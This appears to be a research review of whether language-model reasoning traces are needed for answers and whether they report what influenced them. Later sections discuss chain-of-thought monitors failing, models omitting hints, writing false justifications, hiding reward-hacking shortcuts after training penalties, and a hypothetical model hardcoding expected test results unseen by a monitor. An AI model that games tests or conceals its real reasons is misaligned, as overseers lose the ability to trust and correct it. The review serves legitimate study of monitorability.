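Boppana and colleagues also stopped traces as soon as the probe reached a set level of confidence, and took the probe's prediction as the answer. The reduction in tokens depends on the confidence threshold. The abstract gives reductions of up to 80 percent on MMLU-Redux and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, "with similar accuracy", but no thresholds. In the body of the paper, stopping early cut DeepSeek-R1's tokens by 68 percent on MMLU-Redux at a threshold of 95 percent, and by 50 percent on GPQA-Diamond at a threshold of 80 percent, keeping 97 percent of the original accuracy in both cases.

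A summary by Boppana and colleagues on Goodfire's website gives results for both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. The DeepSeek-R1 results use a threshold of 95 percent, and the GPT-OSS results in the same table presumably do too.

| Model and benchmark | Tokens saved | Accuracy, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
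| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

In both models, the probe needed much more of the reasoning on the harder benchmark before it could predict the answer. Stopping early saved even less reasoning there in GPT-OSS than in DeepSeek-R1, although GPT-OSS had a far higher performativity rate. This supports the idea that GPT-OSS's remaining gap comes more from what the text omits than from answers that were ready at the start.

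The savings show that about a quarter to a third of the text on GPQA-Diamond came after the probe could identify the answer about as accurately as the finished trace. They don't measure how much of a trace is decorative, because a model can still change its answer after the probe becomes confident.

### Larger models have more answers ready

If the need for reasoning depends on difficulty, a small model should depend on its trace for questions that a large one finds easy. Boppana and colleagues tested this on MMLU-Redux with four smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, or trained to imitate its output. Averaged over the trace, the probe's accuracy was 55 percent for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64 for 7 billion, 72 for 14 billion, 73 for 32 billion and 88 for the original with 671 billion.

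In the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply in the second half of the trace. In the largest, it was high almost immediately and then leveled off. The researchers left GPQA-Diamond out of this comparison because it was too hard for the small models, which tended to keep choosing the same option.

These models differ in more than size. The four small ones started from Qwen2.5 models and learned by imitation, so the jump from 73 to 88 percent may partly reflect different training. Probes on most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model also failed, perhaps because the probes' training was unstable. Although the largest model had its answer earliest, its text also caught up with the probe faster than the smaller models' text did.

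Lanham and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023, with a better measure of difficulty. They gave models sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, each with two or three digits, and checked whether a trace changed the answer. At every model size, it did so more often when there were more numbers to add. For any given kind of sum, the trace changed the answer less often in larger models.

Only the length of the sum varied within each set, so this result doesn't depend on comparing two kinds of question. The models also had to write a number instead of choosing an option, which makes lucky matches rare. But the measure is closely tied to accuracy, as it was on the school science questions. The result therefore mostly shows that larger models can add more numbers at once, as we would expect if the conditional view is right.

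The pattern was less simple on the eight multiple-choice tasks described earlier. The trace changed the answer more often in a 13-billion-parameter model than in the 175-billion-parameter one on seven of the tasks, and more often than in still smaller models on six of them. Lanham and colleagues suspect that the smallest models couldn't yet make good use of a trace, which had hardly improved their accuracy. The trace may affect the answer most in models that can reason well in writing and still need to.

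### Turning reasoning off in newer models

Many newer models let users turn reasoning off or limit it, which makes the comparison easier to run. The following results come from different models and tasks:

| Model | Task | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Operations on letters and strings, one solved example | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Putting 4 to 1,024 people in order | 77.1% | 99.9% |
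| Qwen3-14B | MMLU-Pro, exam questions with ten options | 50.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 24% | 63% |

The first row comes from *SyntaxBench* (2026), the second from *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026), the third from *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026), and the last from *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025).

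The gain is larger where the model does worse without reasoning. Some of that is unavoidable, since a model that is already right 90 percent of the time can gain at most 10 points. But the gain also sets a minimum for how often the model needed its trace. Qwen3-14B answered at least 26 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly only when it had its trace, about a third of its correct answers. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, the minimum is about three-fifths of its correct answers, though the test has only 30 problems.

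Models probably need reasoning more on mathematics than comparisons with reasoning on and off indicate, because turning it off often doesn't stop a model from reasoning. In the AIME comparison, Qwen3-8B still wrote 4,062 tokens per problem with reasoning "off", compared with 11,394 with it on. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) counted 113 tokens of self-reflection in the same model's "off" answers to MATH-500, and none in those of an older model without a reasoning mode. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) includes an instruction to reason step by step in its prompt for mathematics tasks, apparently even in "Non-think" mode. A small difference between the two modes may therefore only mean that the model moved its reasoning into the answer.

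Settings that limit reasoning have smaller effects. According to *Exstill* (2026), raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1 to 76.3 percent and used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

The ordering task is the most useful of these for testing the conditional view, because Jiang and Zhai changed the size of the problem but kept the rule the same. Each prompt describes a line of people by listing pairs of neighbors in shuffled order ("Amy is in front of Bob"), then asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. GPT-5 at its lowest effort setting was right at least 94 percent of the time with up to 128 people, and 76 percent with 1,024. GPT-5.4 at medium or high effort was nearly perfect at every size.

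However, a longer list doesn't necessarily require a longer chain of steps. The people at the two ends each appear in only one comparison, so finding either comparison is enough to answer. The trace may have helped GPT-5.4 search a long text, which is different from helping it carry intermediate results forward.

### Unnecessary reasoning can still change the answer

These results support only the claim that the model could have done without a trace on easy questions, which is weaker than the conditional view that the trace is decorative there. Qwen3.6-27B was 8 points less accurate on the letter-and-string tasks when it reasoned. A decorative trace couldn't have lowered its accuracy, so the reasoning must have changed some answers for the worse. Reasoning made no difference to Gemma4-31B's accuracy on the same tasks.

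Dalton's addition results are similar. A model that could solve nearly all of the easier sums immediately, without writing out any reasoning, usually gave wrong answers when stopped partway through its reasoning. Once a model starts writing, its answer can come to depend on text it didn't need to solve the problem. An answer that settles late is therefore poor evidence that the problem was hard.

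### Comparing traces of the same length

Carlon and colleagues examined how an answer improves as a trace grows. They stopped traces at fixed lengths and read the model's preferred option from its probabilities. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 50.4 percent with no reasoning, 60.0 percent after 512 tokens, 70.8 percent after 2,048 and 76.6 percent after 8,192, which was almost its full-trace accuracy. (Traces that ended sooner kept their own answers.)

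To check whether the content mattered, they replaced the partial trace with reasoning of the same length about another question. Accuracy fell by 17.8 points for Qwen3-14B and 18.1 for gpt-oss-20b, so the models needed reasoning about the question at hand, not just more text.

Qwen3-14B didn't need all the text it normally wrote, though. Telling it to be concise and prioritize an early, usable answer cut its median trace on MMLU-Pro from 1,083 to 679 tokens. The instruction raised accuracy from 59.7 to 63.5 percent when the researchers stopped the model at 512 tokens, and accuracy was about the same with or without it at 2,048.

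They also compared effort settings in two gpt-oss models. They let the model finish at low or medium effort, then cut off a high-effort trace for the same question at the same length. Answers from the finished traces were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate, although high effort could be more accurate when the model was allowed to finish. At a fixed cutoff of 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from cases where the lower-effort trace had ended and the high-effort one hadn't. When both were unfinished, the differences were small and mixed.

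The same model can reach an answer to a question after a few hundred tokens at one setting and take longer at another. When the answer appears depends on how the model has learned to spread out its reasoning, as well as on how hard the question is.

### Differences in difficulty and differences in kind

The most serious weakness in Boppana and colleagues' comparison is that MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond differ in more than difficulty. Many MMLU questions ask for a fact, and a trace can add little once the model has recalled it. A model might need a trace for an easy calculation but not benefit from one when asked for an obscure fact.

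Jia and Mu tried to separate difficulty from problem type by running their test with inserted errors on three models and three benchmarks. The table shows each model's ordinary accuracy and then the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains logic, language and arithmetic tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
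|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5% → 3.9% | 74.8% → 22.3% | 57.9% → 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 12.4% | 40.8% → 62.8% | 40.1% → 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 38.5% → 5.1% | 52.4% → 2.7% | 20.2% → 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, errors did more damage on the benchmarks where the model was less accurate. But the kind of problem, or the kind of error, must matter too. Llama was about as accurate on GSM8K as Gemma was on BIG-Bench Hard, yet the errors misled Llama 12 percent of the time and Gemma 41 percent.

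Two narrower comparisons are more convincing. Changing a number or an operation misled Gemma in 3.9 percent of cases on GSM8K and in 64.5 percent on a set of multi-step arithmetic problems that consist entirely of calculation. The size of the numerical change made little difference. Within MMLU, where every question has four options and the researchers used the same five types of error, the rate ranged from 7.5 percent in high-school psychology to 53.7 percent in global facts.

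Jia and Mu regard the comparison within MMLU as their cleanest evidence, and it answers the objection that the benchmarks have different formats. But global facts tests recall. A model that can't reliably recall a fact may rely on a false statement in its trace because it has no better information. The trace then determines the answer without any of the computation that the serial view describes. The arithmetic comparison is closer to the evidence needed to support that view, since a wrong intermediate result in arithmetic usually makes the later steps wrong too.

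They also report that difficulty accounts for 98.8 percent of the variation their statistical model explains, compared with 0.8 percent for the type of error. This is weak evidence about difficulty itself because they measured it by ranking four groups of tasks, so any other difference between the groups counts as difficulty. The scoring program also seems to have marked some correct answers on BIG-Bench Hard as wrong. In a random sample, human annotators put the share of misled answers at 24 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, 15 percent on MMLU and zero on GSM8K. The order is the same as in the program's results, but the gaps are smaller.

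The distilled DeepSeek model seems to be an exception to the pattern, because inserted errors rarely misled it, even on benchmarks where its accuracy was low. Jia and Mu suggest that its training taught it to check its work. But they altered steps in the text after its reasoning section, and the model may already have worked out the answer by then. None of their models has more than 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the pattern holds in larger ones.

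### The effect of the model family

Scalena and colleagues dispute how much difficulty matters, since the position of the commitment boundary in their traces depended more on the model family than on the benchmark. But they left out questions that the model could answer without reasoning, so they compared only hard questions with harder ones, and their sample was poorly suited to finding an effect of difficulty.

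The boundary's position as a share of the trace also depends on both how much reasoning a model needs and how much it writes. Suppose two models each need 500 tokens to solve a problem, but one stops after 1,000 tokens and the other after 3,000. Their boundaries come 50 and 17 percent of the way through. Differences between model families may largely reflect how much each family writes. This is plausible because Carlon and colleagues moved the point at which an answer became available by changing only the effort setting.

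The two findings are therefore compatible. A given model may need more of its trace for harder questions, while the amount of surplus text varies mostly between models. Scalena and colleagues' results are tentative evidence for the first point. They found that traces with passing guesses were longer, and they suggest that harder tasks may contain less unneeded reasoning for this reason.

### Problems too hard for the trace to help

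The conditional view also needs an upper limit, because reasoning can stop helping when a problem is hard enough. When Jiang and Zhai extended their lists to 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort was right 94 percent of the time on the original wording. On a version that mixed "in front of" with "behind", it was right only 65 percent of the time, after an average of 16,641 tokens of reasoning. With reasoning off, it was right 67.5 percent of the time on that version, where guessing would get 50 percent.

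*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports something similar for theory-of-mind questions, which are about what one person believes, sometimes about another person's beliefs. More reasoning effort made no significant difference on two simpler benchmarks and lowered accuracy on the most complex one. Either long written reasoning doesn't help with these questions, or the models haven't learned to reason about them well.

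A trace seems to help most at intermediate difficulty, where the model can't answer at once but can carry out the steps. This matches Lanham and colleagues' finding that the trace often mattered most in a medium-sized model. Accuracy with and without a trace may be similar on easier problems because the model doesn't need the steps, and on harder ones because it can't carry them out, so a small gain doesn't by itself show that a problem was easy.

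### From one generation of models to the next

If difficulty is relative to the model, reasoning that one generation of models needs may be unnecessary for the next. The results on model size suggest this, as does Claude Opus 4.5's ability to solve nearly half of Greenblatt's competition problems immediately. Anyone who claims that mathematics needs a reasoning trace therefore has to specify the model and the problems, and researchers may have to retest the claim when a new model comes out.

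Newer models don't always need written reasoning less, though. On Jiang and Zhai's lists of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 with reasoning off was right 77 percent of the time. The older GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, was right 93 percent of the time, and GPT-5 at its lowest effort setting was right 94 percent of the time. These figures come from separate experiments on the same kind of problem, so the comparison is rough. The gap may be because developers now expect such models to reason in writing and put less work into the models' immediate answers. If so, a newer model could depend more on its trace for some tasks than an older one did.

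If the assumptions behind the theorems on serial computation hold, some problems will always take too many steps for any fixed model to solve without writing out intermediate work. People also tend to give more capable models harder work. With each generation of models, the share of everyday questions that need a reasoning trace could fall, while the most demanding tasks, such as long calculations and proofs, still need one.

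## Whether necessary reasoning also reports what moved the answer

Calling reasoning "decorative" can mean that the text doesn't contribute to the answer, or that it doesn't show a reader why the model gave that answer. The evidence that models need their traces on hard problems addresses only the first meaning, because a trace can be necessary for reaching an answer and still omit something that influenced that answer.

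Written reasoning can also be accurate but unnecessary. A model might work out the price of the pens in its activations and then write down the same calculation, which would explain the answer accurately without affecting it. Deleting or corrupting the text would show that the answer did not depend on it, but not whether the explanation was accurate or left out something that influenced the answer.

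### Four levels of necessity

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that on hard tasks, whether a model needs its reasoning is linked to whether that reasoning reports what moved the answer. On their account, a model that leaves an influence out of its trace may be rationalizing an answer it has already computed. A model that needs the trace to reach its answer can't be doing this, so a monitor should be able to rely on the trace.

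*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, tests this idea and finds it too coarse, because a model may need its trace for one part of a task but not for the part being monitored. In their example, a model diagnoses a patient from symptoms, laboratory values and characteristics such as age, and a monitor is used to detect whether age influenced the diagnosis.

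| Level | What the model needs | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly no trace at all | The case is easy enough to diagnose at once. |
| 1 | A trace to reach the answer | The model has to convert the laboratory values into familiar units, but can then take age into account in one forward pass. |
| 2 | A trace to process age | Age slightly biases the written steps about other things and can't have its effect separately from them. |
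| 3.m | At least m forward passes in a row devoted mainly to age | The model has to reason at length about what the patient's age implies. |

Each level includes the requirements of those before it. Even at the highest level, the model doesn't have to write about age, because it could in principle do that work while writing unrelated words. Still, Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable once m is large enough, as long as training hasn't put pressure on the reasoning text and the text stays readable. They think the tasks of Emmons and colleagues were very likely at this level, which would explain why monitoring worked so well there. They don't say how large m has to be, so the hypothesis would be hard to refute.

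### A minimum count of influenced answers

Bürger and colleagues count reasoning as necessary for an answer if the model's probability of giving that answer without reasoning is below 0.01. They measure this by starting the model's response with "The final answer is:" and reading the probability of each option. Their main task uses thyroid patients' records and has ten possible diagnoses, of which they track the correct one.

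This rule is demanding, because a model that guessed evenly would give each diagnosis 10 percent. A model that gives the correct diagnosis less than 1 percent would almost certainly name a wrong one if it had to answer at once. When it then reaches the right diagnosis with a trace, it can't simply be defending its immediate answer.

To measure the influence of an item in the record, such as the patient's sex, they delete the sentence that contains it and count how often the model still gets the diagnosis right. Here is an invented example for one patient:

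- With the patient's sex in the record, 500 of 1,000 traces end in the correct diagnosis.
- Without it, 400 of 1,000 do.

The model can evidently reach the correct diagnosis about 400 times without knowing the patient's sex. Bürger and colleagues assume that it does so no more often than that when the sex is in the record. At least 100 of the 500 correct answers must then have depended on it, which is 20 percent. In general, if p₁ is the share of correct answers with the item and p₀ the share without it, the minimum is:

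R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

R is set to zero if the item doesn't help. The 20 percent figure is only a lower bound, and the true share could be much higher. The model might rely on the patient's sex in all 500 correct traces and fall back on other evidence when that information is missing, which would produce the same counts.

The monitorability score compares the rate at which traces report the influence with this minimum. If 10 of the 500 correct traces used the patient's sex as a reason, the rate would be 2 percent, a tenth of the minimum, and the score would be 0.1. A score of 1 means that the rate is at least the minimum.

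Among Qwen3-8B's correct responses with necessary reasoning, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent, and a clinical item called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 percent. That item records whether there is a question about the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The traces almost never reported either influence, and both scores were close to zero. Sex and age also scored far below 1 on a second medical task, which had 48 possible conditions.

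Models often begin by repeating the whole record, so a judge model counted an item as reported only if the trace later used it in its reasoning. A trace might include "61-year-old male" in its first line, for example, but give no sign that "male" mattered. The judge agreed with human labels 93 to 95 percent of the time, so labeling errors are unlikely to explain such low scores.

The 19 and 24 percent are averages over only those patients for whom deleting the sentence lowered the rate of correct answers by more than 8 percentage points, so they don't show how often sex or thyroxine matters across all patients. They also don't show which traces the item influenced. In the invented example, nobody could say which 100 of the 500 correct answers depended on the patient's sex. Rerunning one trace without the sentence wouldn't show whether its answer did, because a small change in the prompt can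 alter an early word, after which the two traces may diverge by chance.

An influence can also be frequent without being important. If a patient's sex regularly tips close decisions, it counts toward the minimum, although a fair summary might leave it out. Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that they assume such a factor is one of the main ones. They delete a sentence, which in their sample records says that the patient does *not* have a query about thyroxine use. The model may be reacting to the word "thyroxine" more than to the clinical fact, which would make the influence real but hard for anyone to explain sensibly.

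### Where the influence enters

These results establish Level 1, since the model needed a trace to reach the diagnosis. But it might have reasoned about the laboratory values in writing and taken the patient's sex into account only at the end, in a single forward pass. The trace would then omit sex because the written reasoning didn't use it.

To test this, Bürger and colleagues took traces the model had written without the item in the record. They forced an answer at 20 points along each trace and found the earliest point after which the most likely answer no longer changed. At that point they put the missing sentence back into the record but left the trace and its stored activations unchanged. The model then had one forward pass to use the new information.

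If the item acted separately from the trace, this should have reproduced most of its effect, but it reproduced about 7 percent of the effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine query. In the invented example, where sex raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, 7 percent would be 0.7 points. Most of the influence therefore seems to work through the reasoning, which is Level 2.

A variant of the test kept the words of the trace but let the model recompute its activations with the item in the record. The share rose to 22 percent for the thyroxine query and hardly changed for sex, at 8 percent. So the model may do a little work on the thyroxine query that it doesn't write down while it processes ordinary sentences, but most of the effect of either item appears only when the model can write a different trace.

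The choice of point may make these shares too low. Once an answer has stopped changing, a fact that would have changed it a few sentences earlier may no longer do so. The average effect was in fact close to zero at both ends of the trace and higher in between. The experiment also covered only 13 patients in the test of sex and 14 in the test of the thyroxine query, all with the same diagnosis.

If the result holds up, it supports the "nudged reasoning" account of unfaithful traces, in which an unmentioned influence changes what the model writes about other things. Nobody reading a single trace would know that the text might have been different for a patient of the other sex.

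### Whether an omission is only a summary

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such an omission doesn't prove the account false. A model's computation is spread over many activations, and a trace that compresses it into a sequence of sentences will always leave something out. An incomplete trace can therefore still describe steps that the model really used.

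Researchers tested whether reasoning reports what moved the answer by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. One hint stated that a Stanford professor favored an option, another gave the answer in the question's metadata, and a third marked options with black squares. When three small models switched to the hinted option, at least 80 percent of their traces did not mention the hint, regardless of the model, task or hint.

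Many of these traces still affected the answer, even though the hint was not mentioned in them. In many settings, replacing the whole trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases. Zaman and Srivastava also took traces that the models had written with the professor hint and placed them after the same questions without the hint. This made the hinted option more likely in all three models on all three tasks. An influence can therefore pass through the reasoning text without being mentioned in it, much as Bürger and colleagues found for the patient's sex.

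This is good evidence against the claim that reasoning traces play no part in producing the answer when they don't mention a hint. But the complaint was that the traces leave out the hints, and this evidence doesn't address that.

Another of their experiments tests reporting more directly by sampling multiple traces for the same question. If a trace leaves out the hint only because it is a summary, other traces should sometimes include it. With the professor hint, at least one of 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint for close to 90 percent of questions, while the other two small models stayed below 50 percent. With the metadata and black-square hints, sampling more traces barely raised the rate for any of the three small models. For the larger Qwen3-32B, it raised the rate with all three hints.

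The 90 percent is consistent with a low chance that any single trace mentions the hint. If every trace had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would do so 89 percent of the time, but someone who read only one trace would miss the hint 87 percent of the time. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the flat curves for the other hints are evidence against mere chance. But a very low chance would also produce a nearly flat curve: if one trace in 200 mentioned a hint, at least one of 16 would mention it only 8 percent of the time. The curves also depend on a weak judge, which found only 31 percent of the real mentions, and only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real.

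Their reply works best when the written steps are true and one of them depends on the missing factor. Bürger and colleagues suggest that normal laboratory values may differ between men and women. If a model writes that a hormone level is high, meaning high for a man, the patient's sex has shaped the answer without appearing in the explanation. A doctor might write the same sentence. A consistent habit of summarizing this way could also explain why the omission persists over thousands of traces, so resampling can't distinguish it from concealment.

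The reply answers the charge that the trace is false, but it helps less when a reader is looking for one particular factor. Someone checking whether a model treats men and women differently learns nothing from a trace that omits sex, even if the trace is a fair summary.

Compression also doesn't explain invented reasons, though it can explain why a hint is missing. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine, draws this distinction in describing experiments by Anthropic. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. In another, the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, and the models often wrote false arguments for those answers.

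False reasons may also do more harm than missing ones, because a reader who accepts them may stop looking. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model monitored another. The monitor missed 19 percent of violations when it was given only the actions, and 51 percent when it was also given the full trace. Persuasive reasoning is one possible cause, but OpenAI has not published an explanation or the number of cases.

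Training can also make a model less likely to mention the shortcuts it takes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small experimental training run in which a penalty reached the written reasoning, and open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms, fell by 61 percent. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, while open discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty.

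### What remains of the detached narrator

The strongest form of the detached-narrator reading is hard to maintain for answers that meet the 0.01 rule, because the model had not already chosen those answers. A forced answer may miss a leaning that a probe could find in the activations, but a leaning that gives the right diagnosis less than a 1 percent chance is far from a decision.

The same results weaken an argument for that reading on easier questions. When a model follows a hint without mentioning it, researchers often infer that it chose the answer first and rationalized it afterward. Bürger and colleagues point out that the hint would also go unmentioned if it subtly biased the reasoning. Two of the smaller models they tested, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, would almost never have given some of the hinted answers without writing out their reasoning, yet they still underreported the hint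 in that reasoning.

A narrower claim still stands, about parts of the reasoning, such as text written after the answer has settled, or about particular influences on the answer. At Level 2, the reasoning isn't detached from the answer, because the influence works through the words, but its account of what moved the answer is still incomplete.

At Level 1, a model can be detached even about what a reader most wants to know. Bürger and colleagues imagine a model that needs a long trace to understand a difficult programming task and realize that it can't solve it honestly. Cheating by writing the expected test results into the program takes no planning, so the model can decide to do that in a single forward pass. A monitor could confirm that the model needed its trace and still find nothing in it about the decision to cheat.
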